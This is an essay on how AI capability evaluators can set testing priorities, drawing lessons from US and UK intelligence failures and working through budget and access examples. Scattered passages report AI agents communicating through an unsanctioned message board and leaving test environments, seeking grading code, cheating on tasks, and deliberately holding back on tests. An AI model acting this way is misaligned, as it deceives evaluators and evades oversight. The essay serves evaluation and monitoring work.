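In the 1970s, William Colby tried a shorter list. As Director of Central Intelligence, he ran the CIA and nominally led the other agencies. His list, the Key Intelligence Questions, contained the questions he thought mattered most to policymakers. In *Key Intelligence Questions for FY 1974*, he wrote that he wanted "a better linkage" between the subjects agencies worked on and how they allocated resources. The CIA's *Key Intelligence Questions for Fiscal Year 1975* provided for a brief report on the plans for answering each question and an evaluation of each agency's performance after the year ended.

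The CIA acknowledged in its questions for fiscal 1977 that the questions couldn't systematically guide decisions about resources, even though the system included a short list, a plan for each item and a check at the end. There were too few questions, they were too specific, and they concentrated on current operations. Their priorities also didn't come from the official list for the next five years, so the agencies had two sets of priorities for different purposes.

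The mismatch is hard to avoid because a government may need years to build a satellite or train a linguist, and by then most questions about this year's negotiations will be out of date. An AI evaluator has the same problem if it uses one list to decide both which tests to run now and which to build.

President Clinton's 1995 directive sorted intelligence subjects into tiers, roughly from crises that needed immediate attention down to countries of almost no interest. The tiers made clear where agencies could cut back, but offered little protection if something important happened in a country near the bottom. When the National Intelligence Priorities Framework replaced the tiers, NSA's *NIPF* (2003), a notice to National Security Agency staff, promised a "much more dynamic" process. That is weak evidence of an improvement, since it comes from people introducing a new system to their colleagues.

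### India's nuclear tests

India surprised US intelligence when it first exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. According to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, the State Department's intelligence bureau had warned in early 1972 that the US government gave "relatively modest priority" to collecting information on the subject and that India could prepare a test without the agencies detecting it.

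The Pike Committee, a House inquiry of the 1970s, titled its section on India's 1974 nuclear test "India: priorities lost". The Intelligence Community Staff's official post-mortem, *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974), found that the agencies produced fewer reports in the 20 months before the test. Analysts and collectors may each have assumed that the other was mainly responsible for finding hard evidence of India's intentions. The agencies had specifically requested satellite photographs, but analysts never asked the photographic centre to examine them. The agencies also paid more attention to whether India could build a bomb than to whether it would.

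The agencies missed India's preparations again in May 1998. They had been watching the test site regularly but not constantly, according to Best's (1998) Congressional Research Service report, *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*. George Tenet, by then Director of Central Intelligence, asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out what had gone wrong.

Only one analyst was regularly assigned to the task. For the review, Jeremiah had ten analysts and three support staff spend about five days going through everything the agencies had on the area. They could piece together signs that something might be happening. But India had been active at the site for much of the decade, so those signs would have been harder to interpret before the test than after it.

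This failure shows the risk of neglecting lower tiers. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was among the US government's highest concerns, but India had never been at the centre of its security policy. Jeremiah recommended that agencies weigh important issues within individual countries more evenly against the "rogue states", on which they collected information about everything. A matrix of topics and countries is meant to solve this problem.

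A better ranking might not have been enough. Analysts and policymakers expected the new Indian government to ignore its election promise about nuclear weapons, as they thought a Western party would, because a test would bring heavy economic costs. India also hid its preparations well. The United States had detected an earlier attempt in 1995 and protested, which may have shown India what American satellites could see. Jeremiah attributed the 1998 surprise about equally to US failings and Indian secrecy, and he doubted that a warning would have prevented the test.

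More photographs alone wouldn't have solved the problem either, because the agencies already collected more than they could examine. Jeremiah described the unexamined material as lying "on the cutting room floor". Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, found the official explanations for the 1974 and 1998 failures "strikingly similar". The agencies had known since the first post-mortem that they ranked the subject too low and coordinated badly, but they still had both faults 24 years later.

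### A declaration of war with few resources behind it

On 4 December 1998, Tenet sent a memorandum about al-Qaeda to several CIA officials and his deputy for coordinating the agencies. "We are at war," he wrote, and he wanted "no resources or people spared". *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, concludes that the memorandum had little overall effect.

Tenet's deputy faxed a version to the heads of the major agencies, but only a handful of people received it. The National Security Agency's director believed it applied only to the CIA. CIA officials thought they were already doing all they could, and that Tenet meant the other agencies. Tenet also had little power to settle the matter, since he didn't control the other agencies' budgets and couldn't easily see how they spent their money.

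The CIA made counterterrorism a priority without giving it enough resources. Tenet told the 9/11 Commission that his strategy was to rebuild the whole agency after years of cuts, which would help every part, including the counterterrorism centre. Some officials pointed out that rebuilding everything at once could leave the most urgent work short of support. The centre had 30 to 40 analysts, who worked mostly on collecting information. It created a branch to assess the wider threat only in July 2001. It then struggled to find the roughly ten analysts the branch needed, and the branch's new chief started work on 10 September.

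Tenet denied that he had neglected the problem. He testified that counterterrorism spending had kept growing while other priorities "either stayed flat or were reduced" (CNN, 2004). He also listed the subjects that had competed for resources: China's military build-up, North Korea's nuclear programme, a possible war between India and Pakistan, and combat in the Balkans (Tenet, 2004). A year later, in a memorandum to the CIA's inspector general, he complained that a draft report on his performance showed almost no understanding of how scarce resources had been (Tenet, 2005).

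Tenet and the Commission could both be right, because money may well have moved towards counterterrorism over several years even though the memorandum itself moved very little of it. An order to spare no resources is weak because it doesn't specify which work should stop. If Tenet had named three other projects and transferred their analysts, the recipients could hardly have thought the order applied only to others.

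The Commission proposed a single director to unify the agencies, and Congress created the post and ODNI in 2004. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) calls the effect of the Commission's work "permanent and profound", but ODNI is shrinking. The Fiscal Times' *Gabbard Announces Large Cuts to Intelligence Office Staff and Budget* (2025) reports a plan to cut the office by nearly half and save more than $700 million a year. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, called the office bloated, and ODNI said the changes would strengthen the areas that support the president's intelligence priorities. The Washington Times (2026) reported in June that President Trump had told Gabbard's temporary replacement to downsize the office significantly. These reports don't show that the priorities framework has changed, but a much smaller ODNI would probably have fewer people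 to check whether the agencies follow it.

### Cuts before the Arab Spring

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees Britain's intelligence agencies, examined a different kind of mistake in its annual report for 2011–2012. The agencies had been reducing the resources they devoted to Arab countries when the Arab Spring uprisings began. The region must have seemed a reasonable place to save money, since many of its rulers had been in power for decades.

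Cuts like these can each look safe but be risky in total. For example, if an agency stops watching ten quiet countries, each with a 2% chance per year of a crisis that matters to its customers, the chance of at least one such crisis is 18% in the first year and 64% over five years. This calculation assumes that the countries are independent. The Arab uprisings spread from one country to the next, which made several simultaneous crises more likely than such a calculation suggests.

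More coverage might not have predicted the uprisings, which also surprised the governments they overthrew. It would more likely have helped afterwards, when the agencies needed people who spoke the language and knew the opposition. Similarly, when an AI evaluator drops a domain, its staff forget how the tests work, its contacts among specialists move on, and it has no earlier scores for comparison if capability suddenly jumps.

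### Warning signs chosen in advance

Agencies can watch a low-ranked threat less closely if they know which few signs would show that it was becoming serious. Cynthia Grabo, an American analyst who wrote a handbook on warning in the early 1970s, explained how to do this with indicator lists. Analysts list the observable signs of what an enemy would have to do before an attack, such as calling up reservists or moving fuel. They then make sure somebody is looking for each sign, so the agency doesn't depend on an analyst happening to notice it.

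US agencies developed a method for anticipating surprise attacks over decades, mainly with the Soviet Union in mind. The 9/11 Commission found four steps in nearly all versions of it: imagine how a surprise attack might happen, identify signs of the most dangerous possibilities, collect information on those signs where feasible, and prepare defences. The agencies applied the method to al-Qaeda's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the Commission found no evidence that they regularly applied it to the group's other ways of attacking.

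The counterterrorism centre could have worked out that an attack with a hijacked airliner would need someone who was willing to die and able to fly a large jet. Suspected terrorists training on such aircraft would then have been an obvious warning sign to list. In July 2001, the FBI produced a report about possible terrorists taking flight training in Arizona. In August, the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota, and Tenet received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". Neither the report nor the arrest affected the warnings, because nobody had listed flight training as a sign. The Commission concluded that the methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried".

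An evaluator can write a similar list of warning signs for AI agents that might leave their test environment. The engineer running the test could check every day for messages between agents that should be isolated from each other, and a colleague could search the logs for attempts to find the code that grades the test. Both would need to know in advance when to stop the run. OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board in the Hugging Face incident, so checking for messages might have given useful warning.

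A single warning sign usually justifies only a closer look. As an invented example, suppose 2% of models would try to leave their test environment, and 60% of those models show a certain sign beforehand, as do 5% of other models. If a model shows the sign, the chance that it would try to leave rises from 2% to about 20%. About four in five alarms would therefore be false, which is tolerable if the response is to spend an afternoon reading logs, but not if it is to cancel a release.

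The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that some intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence before a surprise is usually ambiguous, decision-makers often disregard good warnings, and reforms that fix one fault tend to create another. For example, adding more warning signs to a watch list also adds false alarms. If each of ten independent signs has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40%, and people who hear many false alarms stop listening. Richard Clarke, who coordinated US counterterrorism policy before the 2001 attacks, told the 9/11 Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among tens or hundreds of thousands of threat reports.

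Betts's general claim is convincing, but agencies can't use it to excuse any particular failure. The failures to predict the two Indian tests had similar causes, which officials had already identified, and before September 2001 the agencies hadn't seriously used their own method. An evaluator should expect to miss some dangerous capabilities, so it should advise developers and governments to have protections that work even when tests miss something. It should still find out whether it missed each capability because the evidence was ambiguous or because nobody looked.

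### Practices worth borrowing

Long inquiries tend to follow intelligence failures, so the record shows where agencies watched too little but rarely where they watched too much. For example, the detection of India's nuclear test preparations in 1995 drew far less scrutiny than the failure to detect them in 1998. Despite this bias, five practices look useful for choosing which AI capabilities to evaluate.

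Every priority should have a named customer, a person who has agreed to use the result. This discourages tests that nobody will act on. But an agency can also neglect a threat because its customers do. The 1974 post-mortem suggested that the agencies' lack of urgency about India reflected the attitudes of policymakers, so a list based only on requests would have ranked India low too. In late 1999, the National Security Agency's database held enough information to identify one of the future hijackers, but the agency saw its job as answering requests, and nobody had requested this information. An evaluator therefore also needs a named staff member for each threat, with permission to investigate before any customer shows interest.

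Low-ranked threats should get some minimum coverage. An evaluator that spent two staff days per quarter on each of ten such threats would use 80 days a year, or roughly a third of one person's time. In two days, somebody could run an old question set on a new model and read the latest incident reports. This may not be enough, however. The agencies had minimum coverage of India, with one analyst and regular photographs, but they didn't increase it when a party that had promised nuclear weapons took office. Each low-ranked threat should therefore have a trigger for closer study, such as a 15-point rise in a score or a new kind of incident.

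Agencies and evaluators also need a reserve for surprises. Raising an item to Priority 1 doesn't add Hindi speakers, so unless some staff are free, every emergency takes people from other work. Repeated emergencies can also exhaust staff. In January 2000, the CIA lost track of two future hijackers in Bangkok, and the head of its al-Qaeda unit later acknowledged that his overworked staff might have let up after weeks of alerts around the millennium. For an AI evaluator, money for computing is the easiest reserve to keep, but it's often not the most useful because it can't replace a virologist. Agreements with outside specialists who can start within a week would help more.

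Evaluators should review their priorities on a schedule, and the two-year interval in the 2022 memorandum is much too long for AI. At the pace the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow 34-fold in two years. Fixed dates aren't enough even for slower threats. India's new government took office in late March 1998 and began nuclear tests on 11 May, so if reviews were six months apart, one could easily have come before both events and the next after both. Evaluators should also review their list whenever something happens that would have changed their previous decision, such as the release of a powerful model that anyone can download.

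Finally, an evaluator should record what it left uncovered. The 2015 directive came close to this by making managers report each year which work they had changed in response to new priorities. The record should include material that the evaluator collected but didn't examine, like the unread photographs of 1974. If an evaluator runs 500 agent tasks and reads the logs of 40, it should say so, because the model might have tried to cheat in the other 460 without the score showing it.

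Publishing such a record has a drawback. Both the 2015 and 2021 directives require officials to consider the risks of exposing their priorities, and India may have benefited from learning how the United States had detected its preparations in 1995. A developer that knows exactly which tests an evaluator plans to skip could neglect those dangers, and an attacker could seek a model's help with them. The evaluator could publish the names of the threats it hasn't tested and give the details only to governments and the developers concerned.

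### Where the comparison fails

Evaluators can correct a doubtful result much more easily than intelligence agencies can, because they can repeat and vary their tests. The agencies had one chance to interpret what was happening in the Indian desert in May 1998, while an evaluator can give copies of the same model the same task a hundred times, then change the tools or instructions and try again. If a test has a 40% chance of revealing an ability on each run, and the runs are independent, three runs have a 78% chance of revealing it at least once. Repetition helps less when a model deliberately holds back, since it may do so every time.

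Evaluators can also make surprises less damaging by testing a model before its release, whereas an intelligence agency usually has to watch a foreign programme from a distance as it develops. But outside evaluators need the developer's permission, while a spy agency doesn't ask its targets for access. In this, evaluators resemble Tenet in 1998, who had to direct other agencies without controlling their budgets.

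The biggest difference is that many AI capabilities improve together in one model. Photographs of an Indian test site reveal almost nothing about North Korea, but a programming test gives some information about both cyber attack and automated AI research. Evaluators can therefore use one general test to partly cover several low-ranked threats, which agencies can rarely do with countries.

When capabilities grow together, several threats can unexpectedly become more serious at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five threats has a 10% chance of becoming much more serious when a developer releases a new model. The chance that at least three do so at once is under 1% if the threats are independent, but 10% if they always worsen together. An intelligence agency might reasonably keep enough staff and time in reserve for one unexpected crisis at a time, but a single model release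 could require several times that reserve from an evaluator.

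## Dividing the work and setting a budget

Governments, developers and independent groups each have knowledge or access that the others lack. A small team should therefore find out what these groups are testing before it plans its own work.

### Who should test what

An organisation has a comparative advantage in the work where it is furthest ahead of others, or least far behind. In a hypothetical case, a government institute needs 10 staff-weeks for a cyber test and 10 for a manipulation study, while a university group needs 30 and 12. If the institute takes the cyber test and the university takes the manipulation study, the total is 22 staff-weeks, compared with 40 if they swap. The institute should therefore leave the manipulation study to the university, even though it is faster at both.

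Governments have the clearest advantage on classified questions. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of what is now the AI Security Institute, argues that only governments can run evaluations on national security issues, because these require very sensitive knowledge. That claim is too strong for cyber attack and biology, where companies and non-profits already run good tests. It is much more accurate for nuclear weapons. A private team can ask a model about published physics, but it can't tell whether an answer reveals government secrets, and it couldn't legally write an answer key containing them.

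Secrecy makes such results hard to check. The AI Security Institute works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the national security community, and its research agenda omits the details of its work on dual-use science. A government that tests for nuclear risks could still publish which models it tested and when, so that other evaluators know they can skip those tests.

Developers are better placed than outside evaluators to test for dangers that arise before release. The Frontier Model Forum points out that misuse by poorly equipped attackers usually requires wide access to a model, so tests for it can wait until shortly before release. But a model that acts on its own or deceives its testers could do harm while the company is still training it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished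 model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and that an outsider who can only send questions to the model learns nothing about the monitoring or procedures.

Independent groups can build a test once and run it on several companies' models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which METR had more non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier work of this kind. Some groups also specialise by threat. SecureBio (2026), which evaluates biological risks, has contracts from the European Commission and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A general-purpose team that hired one virologist would struggle to match SecureBio.

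### How much access outsiders get

The European Union's Code of Practice says that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators have usually had much less. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed, including these:

| Model | Evaluator | Testing period | Where stated |
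|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | OpenAI's system card |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | METR's report |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days | Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Anthropic's system card |
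| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | OpenAI's system card |

Many companies don't disclose these periods, so the table may not be typical. But the AI Security Institute had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, which suggests that windows haven't grown much since. Short windows can also prevent an evaluation. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of that model because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

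Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually identify only obvious problems. They rarely have time to design a new test, adapt an old one or repeat one that failed. Longer evaluation periods take up more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The developer may also change the model substantially in the meantime, so that the tested version differs from the released one.

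In the autumn of 2026, two developers began letting evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, and named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar pilots with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

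These pilots allow tests that nobody could run from outside. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to check how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six people spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control, both during training and in use. The Apollo pilot takes about 100 staff-weeks, which many small evaluators couldn't spare.

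Access inside the company is also limited. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he would grant outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's work, which may leave the group unable to say whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo had negotiated the right to explain its working conditions publicly. Any evaluator should ask for that right, because otherwise readers may mistake a narrow investigation for a thorough one.

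Publication can be slow too. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but a government waiting for the result may learn it only after the model is released.

### How the European Commission divided its money

Evaluators rarely publish how they divide their funds between threats. One useful exception is a 2025 tender from the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the total at €9.08 million, although the tender site licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists it at €9.33 million. The division comes from SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*:

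| Part of the tender | € million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 2.00 | 22% |
| CBRN weapons | 1.80 | 20% |
| Loss of control | 1.80 | 20% |
| Harmful manipulation | 1.20 | 13% |
| Social risks, such as discrimination | 1.20 | 13% |
| Software for testing AI agents | 1.08 | 12% |

The split is fairly even. Cyber offence gets only 1.7 times as much as manipulation, while estimates of expected harm can differ by a factor of hundreds even for a single threat. An even split makes sense if the first million euros spent on a neglected threat pays for a threat model and a first test, and later millions bring smaller improvements. It also protects funding for threats that nobody has quantified. But every risk needs its own workshops, reporting template and briefings, so more of the money goes on fixed costs. Shared software for agent tests should offset some of those costs.

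The sums are small for what the Commission wants. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, covers new private tests as well as red-teaming and uplift studies on demand. The three-year CBRN contract provides about €600,000 a year. METR estimated the cost of the novice laboratory trial alone at $1.9 million, roughly the value of the whole contract. The AI Office will have to settle for much smaller uplift studies or find other funding for a large one.

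Specialists have also divided the work within the CBRN contract. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists FAR.AI for red-teaming, SecureBio for biological threats and SaferAI for risk modelling, with subcontractors for threat models, CBRN expertise and engineering. The AI Office has little choice but to buy such skills. Its safety unit has just over 40 people, whose technical backgrounds are mainly in cyber security, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

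### Duplication and second opinions

When two teams run the same test, they may leave another threat untested. In the earlier example of threat B, the first test was worth 32 and a second, equally good one added only 6.4. The developer's staff also have to arrange access and answer questions twice.

But one team's result can depend heavily on a choice that another team would make differently. The technology site eWeek (2026) reports that when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model could complete tasks of up to 11.3 hours if its attempts to cheat counted as failures. If they counted as successes, the figure was over 270 hours, beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. METR reported both figures, but if a less careful team had published only one, readers would have had no reason to doubt it.

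A second team can find such problems by scoring the same logs by its own rules, without rerunning the whole test. If that took a tenth as long as the original test and still added 6.4, it would yield twice as much value per week as the original did. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology paid only about £64,000 for an even broader check, an outside review of the AI Security Institute's methods of assessing risk.

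A second opinion is less useful when it comes from the same source as the first. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before release, works with Anthropic, and has contracts from the EU and the United States. It may well be the best choice for each of them, but if one of its tests misses an ability, two companies and two governments could all be falsely reassured. For very important decisions, the second team should use different questions and, ideally, a different method.

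### A budget of 60 staff-weeks

This example uses invented numbers. A team of five has 12 weeks, or 60 staff-weeks, and six possible tests. It has estimated each test's value, in arbitrary units, by how much the result would improve decisions.

| Test | Cost in staff-weeks | Value | Value per staff-week | Weeks of access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber range | 10 | 32 | 3.2 | 1 |
| AI-research tasks | 20 | 44 | 2.2 | 2 |
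| Autonomy tasks | 15 | 27 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Manipulation trial | 25 | 30 | 1.2 | 5 |
| Novice laboratory trial | 50 | 60 | 1.2 | 8 |
| Biology question set | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | Under 1 |

The obvious method is to go down the list by value per week and choose whatever still fits. The team chooses the cyber range, the AI-research tasks and the autonomy tasks, which take 45 weeks. Neither trial fits in the remaining 15 weeks, so the team adds the question set. This plan takes 49 weeks and has a value of 105.

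The team can do slightly better by replacing the autonomy tasks with the manipulation trial. That plan takes 59 weeks and has a value of 108. The manipulation trial adds less value per week, but it uses 10 weeks that would otherwise be idle. Mathematicians call this kind of choice a knapsack problem, because it resembles packing a bag with objects that can't be divided. Six tests allow only 64 combinations, so a spreadsheet can compare them all.

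Now suppose the team holds back 6 weeks for surprises. The best plan that fits in the remaining 54 weeks is the first one, with a total value of 105, which is 3 less than the team could get without a reserve. That plan uses only 49 weeks, so the team actually has 11 weeks in reserve. The reserve would be worthwhile if there were more than a 10% chance of an unexpected threat that needed a test with a value of 30 and fitted into those 11 weeks.

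Adding up the values assumes that no test repeats what another shows. This probably overstates the first plan's value, because the cyber, AI-research and autonomy tests all depend partly on programming skill. If 5 units of the autonomy tasks' value repeated what the other two tests had shown, the first plan would be worth 100 units, and keeping the reserve would reduce the value by 8 units.

### When one uncertain number decides the plan

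The novice laboratory trial has the highest value on the list but isn't in either plan, because it takes 50 weeks. The only useful evaluation that fits in the remaining 10 weeks is the cyber range, and together they are worth 92. If the trial's value were above 76 instead of 60, the pair would be worth more than 108 and become the best use of the 60 weeks. The team would then drop the AI-research tasks, the manipulation trial and the question set because one estimate had risen by just over a quarter. The forecasts behind such estimates can easily be wrong by much more than that.

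Misjudging the trial's value does little harm if the true value is close to the dividing line. Leaving the trial out loses only 4 if it is worth 80, but 44 if it is worth 120. The reserve also makes the choice less sensitive to the exact estimate. With the reserve set aside, the trial and the cyber range no longer fit together in 54 weeks, so the trial would need a value above 103 to displace the other tests.

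A pilot might settle the question. Suppose the trial's true value is equally likely to be 30 or 90, and a five-week pilot would reveal which. If the pilot's work counts towards the full trial and the value is 90, the team runs the trial and the cyber range, together worth 122. If the value is 30, the team uses the remaining 55 weeks for the cyber, AI-research and manipulation tests, together worth 106. The average is 114, which is 6 more than without the pilot. If none of the pilot's work carries over, the trial and the cyber range no longer fit in the remaining 55 weeks. The team would then choose the same plan whatever the pilot showed, and would lose 2 by running it.

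A small pilot can test the assumptions of a larger trial, though it can't measure uplift. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of people without AI to finish the core tasks, but only 6.6% did. In a pilot with 30 such people, the chance of two or fewer finishing would be about 68% at the actual rate, but only 6% at the planned one. If only two had finished, that would have been a good reason to make the tasks easier or recruit more people for the trial. Since these participants use no AI, an evaluator could run the pilot before the model is available.

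Sharing the laboratory trial with a partner changes the budget more. If another organisation covers half of the trial, it takes 25 weeks of the team's budget, the same as the manipulation trial, and has twice its value. The best plan then becomes the laboratory trial, the cyber range, the AI-research tasks and the question set, with a total value of 138. The laboratory trial is in the best plan once the partner covers at least 15 of its 50 weeks. However, partners will probably want a say in the design, and a developer that pays for a trial of its own model has an interest in the result. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and computing resources.

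If no partner comes forward, the team can rotate its tests. The AI-research, autonomy and manipulation tests use exactly 60 weeks in one quarter, and the laboratory trial and the cyber range use 60 in the next. Over six months, the team runs everything except the question set, for a total value of 193. Repeating the best single-quarter plan would give 216 if every test were worth as much the second time. Rotation gives more value if a repeat is worth less than about 79% of the first run.

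Rotation suits laboratory trials because they show roughly how much current models help people in general, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests applying their findings to comparable models. It suits cyber tests less well because a range that was too hard for models one quarter may be easy the next. The team could repeat the cyber range every quarter and rotate the other tests, but it would then cover fewer capabilities in total.

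### A three-week window

All these plans assume that the team can use the model for as long as it likes. If the developer lends it for only three weeks, the team can't run the laboratory trial, which takes eight weeks, or the manipulation trial, which takes five. The best remaining plan combines the cyber range, the AI-research tasks, the autonomy tasks and the question set. It is worth 105 and is also the best plan with a reserve. Together, the three-week limit and the reserve therefore reduce the best plan's value by 3. The laboratory trial's exact value no longer matters, because the team can't run it in the time available.

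Staff time is also limited during the three-week window. Five people can supply only 15 of the plan's 49 staff-weeks in that time, so at least 34 must come before or after it. The team can build environments and check scoring scripts on an older model beforehand, and read most of the logs afterwards. If the autonomy tasks aren't ready on the first day, the team will probably have to drop them, which would reduce the plan's value to 78.

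An extra week of testing may add a great deal or almost nothing, so a team should work out which tests fit in windows of different lengths before it negotiates. With twenty business days, this team would have a fourth week to repeat failed runs but could not fit in any more tests. With one week, it could run only the cyber range and the question set, worth 34. If the developer won't extend the window, Charnock and colleagues suggest asking for deeper access instead. For example, a team that can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers can get a reliable result from fewer runs.

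Some tests can wait until after release. METR occasionally evaluates public models without the developer's involvement, and an evaluator could run a manipulation trial the same way if the public version will argue about politics. The result would come too late for that release but in time to inform the next. A laboratory trial is harder to run this way because the public version may refuse the biology questions. The evaluator would still need the developer to switch off those safeguards, but could reasonably ask for eight weeks of access if the model is already on sale.
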